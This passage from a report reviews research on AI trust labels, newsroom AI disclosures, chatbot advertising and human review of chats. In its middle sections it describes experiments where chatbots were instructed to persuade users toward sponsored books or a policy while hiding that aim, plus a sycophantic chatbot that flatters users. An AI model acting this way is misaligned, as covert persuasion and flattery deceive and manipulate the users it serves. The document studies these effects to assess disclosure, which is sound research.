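With six lemons in ten, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. The table shows how often a delegated answer would be right with and without the scores, calculated from the experiment's settings. For comparison, the researchers expected people who answered for themselves to be right about 55% of the time.

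| Lemons among the ten systems | System chosen at random | System chosen from those with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

A typical participant should therefore always delegate when there are three lemons and never when there are nine. With six, they should delegate only if they can see the scores. Seeing the scores should have made people delegate more often in the six-lemon market, but it had no significant effect on how often they delegated in any of the three markets.

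Participants who saw the scores picked fewer low-quality systems, or "lemons". In each set of ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right answers when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Many people in that market kept delegating even though they would have done better alone, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback about how common the lemons were.

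These gains were large partly because the lemons were so bad. Each decision had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, and a system that is right only 15% of the time does much worse than that. Real systems with poor data are more likely to do somewhat worse than advertised, so labels that helped people avoid them would prevent fewer mistakes.

Another 30 people saw both the accuracy score and the data quality of each system, in a market with nine lemons and one good system. They could identify the good system with certainty, and almost all of them would have earned the most by using it every time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They still delegated more than people who saw no scores in the same market, and got about three more answers right in every ten. If they had delegated every decision, they would have got about five more answers right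 out of 30.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI regardless of the scores. The market could also have put them off, since nine of the ten systems on offer were bad. The researchers tested full disclosure only in that market, so it is unclear whether people would hold back as much if most systems were good.

The scores in this experiment were always accurate because the researchers assigned them. Participants knew what the scores meant and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. A real label has to overcome both doubts about its issuer and the reluctance to delegate that Erlei and colleagues found.

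### How developers can game a check

Companies will work towards whatever earns a valuable label. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes what happened when eBay changed the criteria for a marketplace badge. eBay had relied heavily on buyers' feedback, so a courier strike could count against a seller. It switched to measures that sellers could control, such as whether tracking data showed that they had shipped on time. Keeping the badge then depended less on what buyers reported about their experience, so the badge's meaning changed even if no seller cheated.

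Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that public report cards on healthcare led providers to select their patients, since a surgeon who avoids the sickest people will have better results. AI developers seeking certification may be able to choose the test as well as the cases. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global Group of Experts Advises on Concrete Steps* warns that unless governments state what certification should achieve, developers may pick whichever frameworks suit them best.

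Computer scientists have tried to use cryptography to make false claims harder to make. A developer can keep its model secret but publish a mathematical proof that, for example, a particular output came from the model it advertised. Projectvail calls this *verifiability* in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*. Such proofs would stop a company from getting one model certified and then quietly serving customers a cheaper one.

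In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that methods for proving claims about AI models can themselves lead to misplaced trust. To use these methods, researchers first have to turn a messy question, such as whether a company developed its system responsibly, into something a computer can calculate. They argue that existing methods involve systematic fallacies at this step, which dishonest developers can exploit, so people can draw a wrong conclusion from a valid proof.

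An invented case shows how. Suppose a label requires 90 right answers on a test of 100 cases, and a developer's system is right only 85% of the time. The system has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer privately tries ten independent tests and publishes a proof of its best result, the chance of having a pass to publish is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The proof would be genuine, because the system did get at least 90 answers right on that test, but customers would be misled because they never heard about the other nine tests.

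A developer could commit to one version of the model before an auditor chose the test cases, and cryptography could then prove that customers were getting the same version. Paris and colleagues want non-technical checks as well, because audits also depend on people and institutions. Someone independent has to decide what the test should measure, for which users, and what happens to a developer that hides a failure. In an interview study that OwnYourAI summarises, experts and lay users wanted frequent re-checks of high-risk systems. The experts also proposed testing doctors and software together, which would show whether the doctor's review made the results better or worse.

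Paris and colleagues argue that loopholes limit what the proofs can establish, but they do not show how often developers exploit those loopholes. A proof that rules out one kind of fraud is still useful, as long as the label does not present it as proof of anything more.

### Labels for quality and labels for aims

Most of these labels concern quality. The scores in Erlei and colleagues' market covered accuracy and data, and a proof of origin shows only which model produced an output. A system could pass all these checks and still favour its owner over its user.

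The MyJob label and Pfeuffer's traffic light each covered several qualities at once, because both drew on the Commission's seven requirements, which include technical robustness, privacy, fairness and human oversight. A fairness requirement limits what a system may aim at, and could stop MyJob from rejecting women because they are women. But MyJob would still work for the employer, and the label did not suggest otherwise.

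Participants seem to have read more into the label. The measure of affective trust included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being", and in the third experiment the label raised affective trust about as much as cognitive trust. The word "trustworthy" may partly explain this. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios, but it made them see the AI as more benevolent. An organisation that has tested only whether a system works would mislead fewer people by calling it "reliable" rather than "trustworthy".

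The assurances about FinBot, the robo-adviser in Tausch and colleagues' study, came closer to addressing its aims. FinBot had a certificate for unbiased processes and a proof that it took customers' preferences into account. But an adviser could take those preferences into account by giving every cautious customer a low-risk portfolio, and still fill it with the low-risk funds that paid the bank the highest commission.

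An auditor could catch this the same way as the holiday assistant's bias, by checking the options that customers never saw. Specialists have also begun to audit AI models for hidden aims, but none of the labels in these experiments reported either kind of check.

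## News articles: telling readers that editors reviewed the AI's work

News articles rarely carry an auditor's label, but some outlets tell readers in a note that AI helped with the article, and sometimes that an editor checked the result. The EU's AI Act does not require such a note if a human has reviewed the text, so these outlets mostly disclose by choice. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) describes guidelines that recommend saying that humans oversaw the work, naming the responsible editors and telling readers where to report errors. The people who write these guidelines assume that readers will trust an article more if they know more about how the outlet made it.

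### One line or a detailed note

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory. They recruited 40 people from around the campus of a research institute. Most were young, and all had some experience with AI tools. Six later said they had missed or skipped the notes in at least one session, despite instructions to read them, so the researchers analysed only the other 34.

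Participants read 12 short articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle, in three sessions of four articles each. ChatGPT had produced each article by making small changes to a real news story or writing a new version of it. In the first session, nobody saw a note about the AI. In the other two, one group saw a one-line note and the other saw a detailed one.

When ChatGPT had written a new version, the single line read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed note listed the AI's tasks, such as drafting and "factual synthesis", said that human editors had reviewed the final version, and gave an address for reporting errors. For the lightly changed articles, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed note listed several editing tasks and said that a human journalist had reviewed, edited and approved everything.

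After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, which gave a trust score from 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to see the original story's headline and publisher. The researchers falsely told them that tokens were limited. At the end of each session, participants rated the fictional outlet behind the articles and said whether they would subscribe to it.

| Measure | No note | One line | Detailed note |
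|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, all topics | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Participants who would subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

Trust fell only when readers saw the detailed note, and only for lifestyle articles. Even that result is slightly uncertain, because the stronger of the two lifestyle comparisons has the higher published *p*-value (.040, against .023). That should not happen if the researchers corrected both tests together, so one figure is probably wrong. The drop in subscriptions looks larger but narrowly missed significance overall (*p* = .059). It was significant when AI had written most of the text, and in that case only 22% of those who saw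 the detailed note would subscribe.

Everyone read the articles without notes first, so tiredness or the interviews between sessions could explain some of the changes. The comparison between the two kinds of note avoids this problem, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

At the end of the study, the researchers showed participants both kinds of note and asked which they preferred. Of the 34 participants, 22 chose the detailed note and 11 chose the single line, though eight of those 11 wanted a way to open further details. Some complained that the single line did not assure them that a human had approved the article. Most participants therefore preferred the kind of note that had been associated with lower trust. People may want information even if it lowers their trust, as when a used car's repair history makes a buyer trust the car less.

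The human editors in the detailed note were fictional. The researchers used ChatGPT's new versions unchanged, except for deleting a paragraph where a text ran too long. The lower trust was therefore not unfair to any editor, and any trust the fictional editors had inspired would have been unearned.

### Why more checking need not be a bad result

Participants checked sources more often when they saw either kind of note. Prajod and colleagues had intended using a token to check sources as a sign of low trust, but in the interviews 22 people said they had used one out of interest in the topic, and only 19 mentioned trust. Eight had used a token because they had reached the last article. If they were using up tokens they thought were scarce, this would have increased checking in the later sessions, which were the ones with notes.

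Checking the source is a sensible response to learning that software wrote an article, even if doubt prompted the check. A reader who takes the outlet's word for everything cannot rely on it appropriately. Someone who finds that the story came from the BBC may believe it more firmly than before, and with better reason. But checking takes time, and nobody can check every article they read.

The extra checking would be most useful on the articles most likely to contain mistakes, but the published averages give little sign that readers focused on those. With the detailed note, participants checked about 51% of the articles that ChatGPT had lightly changed and 40% of those it had largely written. With the single line, they checked 41% and 42%. The groups were small enough that these differences could be due to chance, but participants didn't clearly check more of the articles where AI had done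 the most. The researchers also didn't plant errors for participants to find, so we can't tell from the experiment whether checking helped anyone.

A single line may also encourage a less useful kind of checking. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, recorded the eye movements of 34 readers in an experiment with the same design. Readers who saw the single line looked at the page for longer and moved their eyes around it more, especially when AI had only edited the article. The detailed note did not have this effect, despite being much longer. The researchers suggest that readers of a short note know AI took part but not how, so they search the text for traces of it. That search is unlikely to succeed, because in an earlier study they cite, people's accuracy in telling AI-written news from human-written news was close to chance.

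### People who admit to using AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines trust in the person or company that uses AI, whereas readers of a news article judge a text and an outlet. Its 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, compared people and firms that disclosed using AI with others that did not. The cases included professors, job applicants, analysts, graphic designers and investment funds. Trust was lower after disclosure in every experiment.

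Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), the University of Arizona's account of Schilke and Reimann's research, reports some of the drops in trust. Students' trust dropped by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still declined when Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wordings, such as a statement that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

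They explain the loss in terms of *legitimacy*, the perception that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. People expect a professor to do her own grading, and mentioning AI draws attention to her departure from that expectation. The loss was smaller among people who liked new technology or thought AI was accurate. But people who used AI often were no more forgiving than others, according to *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an essay the two researchers wrote for EGADE, a Mexican business school.

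Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divided legitimacy into three judgements. *Typicality* is whether the behaviour is normal for the job, *commitment* is whether the person is putting in care and effort, and *authenticity* is whether the work is sincere and their own. They asked 130 Americans about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and their written answers touched on all three judgements. One respondent thought such people "could be seen as taking the easy route". But the questions had already defined one form of legitimacy as doing what is right and sincere, so sincerity was likely to come up in the answers.

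In another experiment from the follow-up, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Average trust in the director was 2.38 when participants saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT and 2.81 when they did not (*d* = 0.46). They also found him less typical, less committed and less authentic when they saw this. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice something unusual and then doubt the director's effort and sincerity. The data fit this order, but the researchers did not vary the three judgements separately, so the experiment cannot show that one causes the next. A dismissal letter is also an extreme case, since most people would want their employer to write one personally.

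If the legitimacy explanation is right, telling readers that an editor reviewed an article addresses only part of the problem. It gives them a reason to expect fewer errors, but those who think the reporter took a shortcut may still think less of the reporter. An outlet might do better to describe the human work behind the story, such as the two days the reporter spent interviewing residents. The explanation also implies that the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes an ordinary part of office work, because mentioning it would no longer seem unusual.

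Not disclosing the use of AI also carries a risk. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, reports a similar preliminary finding in journalism. Naming AI in the byline from the start did not significantly change credibility, but revealing it only later reduced the credibility of both the article and its source.

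### Notes in ten real newsrooms

Trusting News, an organisation that trains journalists to earn the public's trust, worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that already used AI. As it describes in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, each newsroom wrote notes disclosing the use of AI in its own stories and ended each note with a link to a survey. A journalist had reviewed the AI-assisted content in every case, and most of the notes mentioned this.

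Of the readers who answered, 42% said the note made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. Yet 47% felt positive about the information in the note, and 32% felt negative. As in the laboratory, people could welcome the information and still trust the story less because of it.

The survey respondents were real readers of real articles, which is rare in this research, but they chose to take part and probably had stronger views on AI than most. About 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. The survey had no comparison group, so the results depend on readers' own estimates of how a note had changed their minds. Journalists actually did the review described in the notes, but the survey did not show how many errors they caught.

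Trusting News and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota also ran two controlled experiments. In one, 3,995 people read a story from an invented outlet. Some saw no label or a label stating that the outlet had used no AI. The others saw one of four labels, each with more information than the one before:

- AI was used.
- AI was used, and how.
- AI was used, how, and that a human had reviewed the result.
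- AI was used, how, that a human had reviewed the result, and why the outlet had used AI.

People had the most confidence in the outlet when they saw no label or a label saying that no AI was used. Among people told that AI was involved, confidence rose with the amount of information, the opposite of the detailed note's effect in the laboratory. This increase came mainly from people who generally trusted the news, who also reacted most strongly to the mention of AI. People who distrusted the news had little confidence in the outlet whichever label they saw.

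The other experiment, with 2,008 people, used real stories from Swiss Info and USA Today. The wording of the notes varied only with how AI was used, and every note linked to the outlet's AI policy. A note about AI translation made almost no difference to trust, and the small drop after a note about AI summaries could be due to chance. More than 80% of people noticed a note beside or below the article, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over a label. Many readers would therefore miss the expandable notes that participants in the laboratory had asked for.

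### Two disclosures in one sentence

A note saying that an editor reviewed the AI's work also tells readers that AI was used, as does a clinic's statement that a doctor checks its AI. If learning about the AI lowers trust more than learning about the editor raises it, an experiment that compares the note with no note will show lower trust with the note, and the assurance of oversight may seem to have backfired.

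Let *N* be average trust without a note, *A* the average when readers learn only that AI was involved, and *B* the average when they learn about both the AI and the editor. The total effect of the note is then

*B* − *N* = (*A* − *N*) + (*B* − *A*).

In an invented example, trust is 10.3 without a note, 9.5 with a note about the AI alone, and 10.0 with a note about both the AI and the editor's review. Disclosing the AI lowers trust by 0.8 points and mentioning the editor raises it by 0.5, so the full note lowers trust by 0.3. An outlet that had already decided to disclose its use of AI would still gain trust by mentioning the editor.

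Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people learned that a human had reviewed the AI's output, but this does not show whether it would have fallen further without the reviewer. They also found a loss when people already knew about the AI, so surprise cannot be the whole cause. Hearing someone mention AI may also remind people of their objections to it.

There is good evidence that revealing AI use usually lowers trust. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, tested notes about different AI tasks with 683 people and found that the notes lowered perceived trustworthiness for every task. How much trust falls seems to depend on how much of the work readers attribute to AI. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than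 those labelled "AI-assisted". A possible reason, according to research cited in *More Human or More AI?* (2026), is that people who see a plain "AI-generated" label assume no human took part. Telling readers that an editor reviewed the work could correct that assumption.

The labels that Trusting News tested also suggest that oversight helps once readers know about the AI, because confidence rose as the labels gave more information. But the rise across all four labels doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning human review, since readers may have responded to the explanations or simply to a more detailed label. The fairest test compares the label that explained how the outlet had used AI with the one that also mentioned human review.

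Two results point the other way. In the investment experiment, readers found human-supervised AI less credible than AI alone, although both labels revealed the AI. In the laboratory study of news, both notes revealed the AI, but the detailed note, which also mentioned human review, had lower trust scores for lifestyle articles. Those lower scores may not be due to the mention of review, because the detailed note also disclosed more use of AI. It listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, while the single-line note referred to "an extra layer" of editing.

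It may also matter whether readers can check what the note tells them. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), Toff and Felix Simon found that disclosing AI use made readers trust news less, but listing the article's sources largely offset the loss. Readers can look up a source, but they have to take the outlet's word that an editor did her job. Disclosing AI use probably causes most of the loss of trust in news, and mentioning an editor may recover some of it, though no study here measures how much.

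Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly giving readers one of four notes on the same article:

| | No mention of review | Review mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **No mention of AI** | No note | "An editor checked this article." |
| **AI mentioned** | "AI helped write this article." | "AI helped write this article, and an editor checked it." |

The lower row would show how much an editor's review raises trust once readers know about the AI, and the left-hand column would show how much revealing the AI lowers it. The upper row would show whether readers value an editor's review as much when nobody has mentioned AI. The researchers would need to keep the description of the AI's role exactly the same and ask what readers had assumed beforehand. Almost everyone in the laboratory study already believed that journalists use AI, so they did not take the absence of a note to mean that no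 AI was used.

*Readers' perceived credibility of news stories with AI authorship*, a thesis with 262 participants, uses a related design that pairs a human or AI byline with either no explanation of the reporting process, a short one or a long one. To learn whether a note improves readers' judgement as well as their trust, researchers would also need to put errors in some articles and see which articles readers still believed.

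## Consumer chatbots: telling users about advertising and human review of chats

Someone who asks a chatbot about mattresses or panic attacks can't tell from the answer whether a company paid to influence it, or whether the operator's staff may read the conversation later. Users learn these facts only if the operator tells them. Readers of a news article, by contrast, can see which outlet published it and which advertisements surround it.

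### What companies say about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that labelled ads appear below answers. A separate system chooses each ad based on the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, past chats and ChatGPT's memories of the user. Advertisers cannot read the chats or alter the answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. A sample screen in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a note beside the ad stating that ads do not influence answers.

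If this is accurate, ChatGPT avoids the fault of the imaginary holiday assistant, which favoured hotels that had paid for access. But the only evidence users have is OpenAI's own statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* similarly describes the company's privacy claims as stated principles, not audited facts.

OpenAI has also changed how it ranks and labels ads since February. At first it said it would show the most relevant of several suitable ads first, but its help page now says that advertisers' bids count too. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* reports that the word "Sponsored" at the top left became "Ad" on the right. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the first ads had a shaded box and an unmissable label, while the latest have no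 box and a label off to one side. A spokesperson told AdExchanger that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad.

In a newer format, people who click an ad can chat with the advertiser's own agent. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of these "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. The promise that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers is little help to someone talking to one of these agents.

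Google places ads closer to the answer. In AI Mode, its conversational search, ads can appear within or alongside the AI's response in sections labelled "Sponsored", according to a Google statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. In March 2026 Google said that people who connected their personal apps to AI Mode saw no ads, and that this wasn't changing "right now". It has since started testing ads for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot, Claude, will stay free of ads because the company wants Claude to act unambiguously in users' interests.

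Six weeks into its ad test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It did not define the metrics or publish any figures. Readers don't know whether it compared users who saw ads with similar users who did not, so they cannot tell whether trust held steady or the company had no good way to detect a fall. Average trust could also stay level if the users who disliked the ads most had left or moved to a plan without them.

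### Does a "Sponsored" label change what people choose?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot favours advertisers. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading AI models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored".

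Some participants used a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Others used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these groups got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. For another of these groups, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

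Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
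| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and label together lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, without correction for multiple comparisons, the effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026. The second study began on the day OpenAI started its American test, so its participants may have been thinking about advertising in chatbots.

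Even a 12-point fall would have left the persuasive chatbot far ahead of the neutral one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot told them. The chatbot did much of its persuading by describing the unlabeled books flatly or with caveats, which predicted people's choices better than its praise for the sponsored books did. A label on a sponsored book gives people no reason to doubt a lukewarm description of an unlabeled one.

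Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and what the study was about, most of those who had kept their book still wanted it, but the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels.

They may have been right to. The chatbot searched for the five books closest to each request, and the sponsored book was chosen at random from those five, so on average it suited the reader as well as the others did. Real advertisers pay to promote a particular product, whether or not it suits the customer. A bank customer faces the same risk when the bank earns more from one credit card than another.

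According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does not argue for products in its present ads. If that is true, the experiment is a poor guide to those ads. It is more useful as a test of whether users would notice if OpenAI's account were false. Only 22% of people who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias. Clear labels could even make such influence harder to spot, since people who see labeled ads have reason to assume that everything else is impartial.

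### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Another experiment told people more and found a much larger effect. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 British adults to chat with an AI about a policy issue. The researchers told every participant that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. They had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

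One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, modelled on the AI Act's requirement to tell chatbot users they are dealing with an AI. A third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI notice alone, and 6.3 points with the notice and instructions.

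The AI notice probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions also rated the chatbot as colder and the conversation as more manipulative. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

It is unclear why this disclosure halved the persuasion when the warning about sponsored books barely changed choices, since both revealed that the chatbot had something to promote. Learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim may have put people on guard, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test that part of the disclosure separately. People may also care more about who is trying to change their politics than about who is recommending a book.

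Less persuasion is not always an improvement, because someone who discounts a sound argument on the grounds that a campaign paid for it has moved away from appropriate reliance. A change in attitude does not show whether the arguments were sound. The disclosure in this experiment was certain to be true, but a real campaign could describe its instructions falsely, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

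### Who may read the conversation

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a form of human review that checks the user instead of the AI. When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small trained team, which can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

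These reviewers decide whether the user is dangerous. Nobody in the process checks whether ChatGPT gave the right dose of a medicine, the way the dermatologist checks a mole or the editor checks an article. A user who hears that "trained staff review conversations" could easily think that this makes the answers more reliable.

The passage came in the middle of a long post about mental health. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that people were "incensed" by it. Anyone who missed both the post and the reaction did not know about the monitoring before they typed, so for them it was hardly announced.

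OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives more detail, explaining that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then read them in context, including patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The criteria for telling the police are flexible, because someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the system and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress.

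By then OpenAI was facing the opposite complaint, that it had reported too little. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* describes a lawsuit by the government of British Columbia over a school shooting that killed nine people. The government alleges that OpenAI failed to pass on the attacker's conversations. Whistleblowers claim that the safety team flagged the conversations in June 2025 and that senior managers overruled advice to call the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter.

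In a Florida case, OpenAI did alert the FBI to a man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by USA Today. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The file that reached the local police contained two months of his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies.

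OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post of 30 October. That is roughly one for every six million weekly users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post doesn't break down the figure, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gives no baseline for comparison. To judge the system, the public would need to know how many of the people referred were dangerous, and how many dangerous people the reviewers failed to refer. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

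Anthropic has also reported conversations to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two such reports within six weeks and objects that the company has published no threshold for making them.

### Reading chats to improve the product

OpenAI's statements about safety didn't mention another group of people who read users' chats. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible answers from one to seven, partly so that ChatGPT will flatter users less. They don't see usernames, and a filter first removes names and addresses, but OpenAI accepts that the filter can miss unusual identifying details.

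The setting that allows this is on by default for individual users, including those who pay for Plus or Pro. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. It later pointed to a page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". The August 2025 statement was true, but a user who knew only that statement could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that nobody would read a chat unless it seemed dangerous.

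In some of the chats 404 Media saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential. This suggests they cared about privacy and did not expect a human reader, but it doesn't show that they would have written less if they had known about the contractors. Some might have gone ahead anyway because they had nobody else to ask.

The anger in August 2025 is weaker evidence still. It shows that some people objected, but people who don't mind rarely post about it, and those who objected may have kept using ChatGPT as before. The number of weekly users can't show whether trust fell either, because someone who stops mentioning his depression to ChatGPT but still asks it for recipes every day is counted the same as before.

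Researchers would need to tell some randomly chosen users about human review, and not tell others, to find out whether the news made people more guarded. OpenAI's announcement doesn't allow that comparison because it was available to everyone at once. Any change in conversations afterwards could also have come from other events, such as the release of GPT-5 in the same month.

### Trust in the answer and trust in the operator

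Patients in the focus groups on heart care asked whether their care team had reviewed an AI tool's results and who might sell their data. Chatbot users have both of these separate concerns. They may trust that an answer is correct but doubt that the operator will treat them well, or the reverse.

Experiments have begun to measure trust in a chatbot's competence separately from trust in its character. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a *sycophantic* chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them. Some saw a banner warning them about this. The warnings lowered moral trust slightly (*d* of about −0.17) and performance trust a little less (−0.11). Warned participants were also less inclined to use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood by it, and its influence on them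 did not change. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

Both kinds of trust fell in that experiment, but learning about human review could raise one and lower the other. Users who learn that contractors rate ChatGPT's answers have some reason to expect better answers from later versions, but also to worry about strangers reading their chats. Learning that the safety team reviews chats gives users no reason to expect more accurate answers. It may reassure someone who fears violence and alarm someone who writes dark fiction, so a single average for "trust in ChatGPT" could hide two large changes in opposite directions.

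Distrust of the operator can also make the answers worse. Suppose a father in a custody dispute asks a chatbot why he sleeps badly, but leaves out how much he drinks because he fears that someone will read it. The chatbot may then suggest a new mattress. His caution about the company may be reasonable, but it gives him less reason to rely on the advice.

This effect is hard to measure in a study because participants usually know that the researchers will read what they type, so even those told nothing about human review may hold back. Only a chatbot's operator could run the comparison on ordinary conversations, by varying how prominently it tells users who may read their chats.

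## Telling users that checking the AI is their job

Usually only the user is there to check a chatbot's answer, and many chatbots display a short notice saying so. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) describes the typical notice, which appears before the first message or inside the chat and warns that the output may be wrong.

A notice telling users to check an AI's output gives them the job of overseeing it. The company makes no promise of review that could be false, unlike a clinic that says a dermatologist will review the AI's results. The notice protects people only if it leads them to check and they can recognise mistakes.

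Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. When respondents marked the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices, they liked advice to double-check or verify the results much more than the statement that AI can make mistakes. The survey did not test whether the phrases they liked would make them check more. Some wanted to know how to check, or how often the AI was wrong, information that one-line notices rarely include.

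### Warnings about a biased AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether a picture contained more dark cells or more light cells, which people could judge almost perfectly without help. Participants classified 60 pictures while an AI suggested a diagnosis for each, and then 25 more with the AI switched off.

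The supposed AI was right about 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong about all ten that had one particular mixture of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Vicente and Matute counted how often participants made the same mistake. Participants who kept making it once the AI was off had probably picked up its bias.

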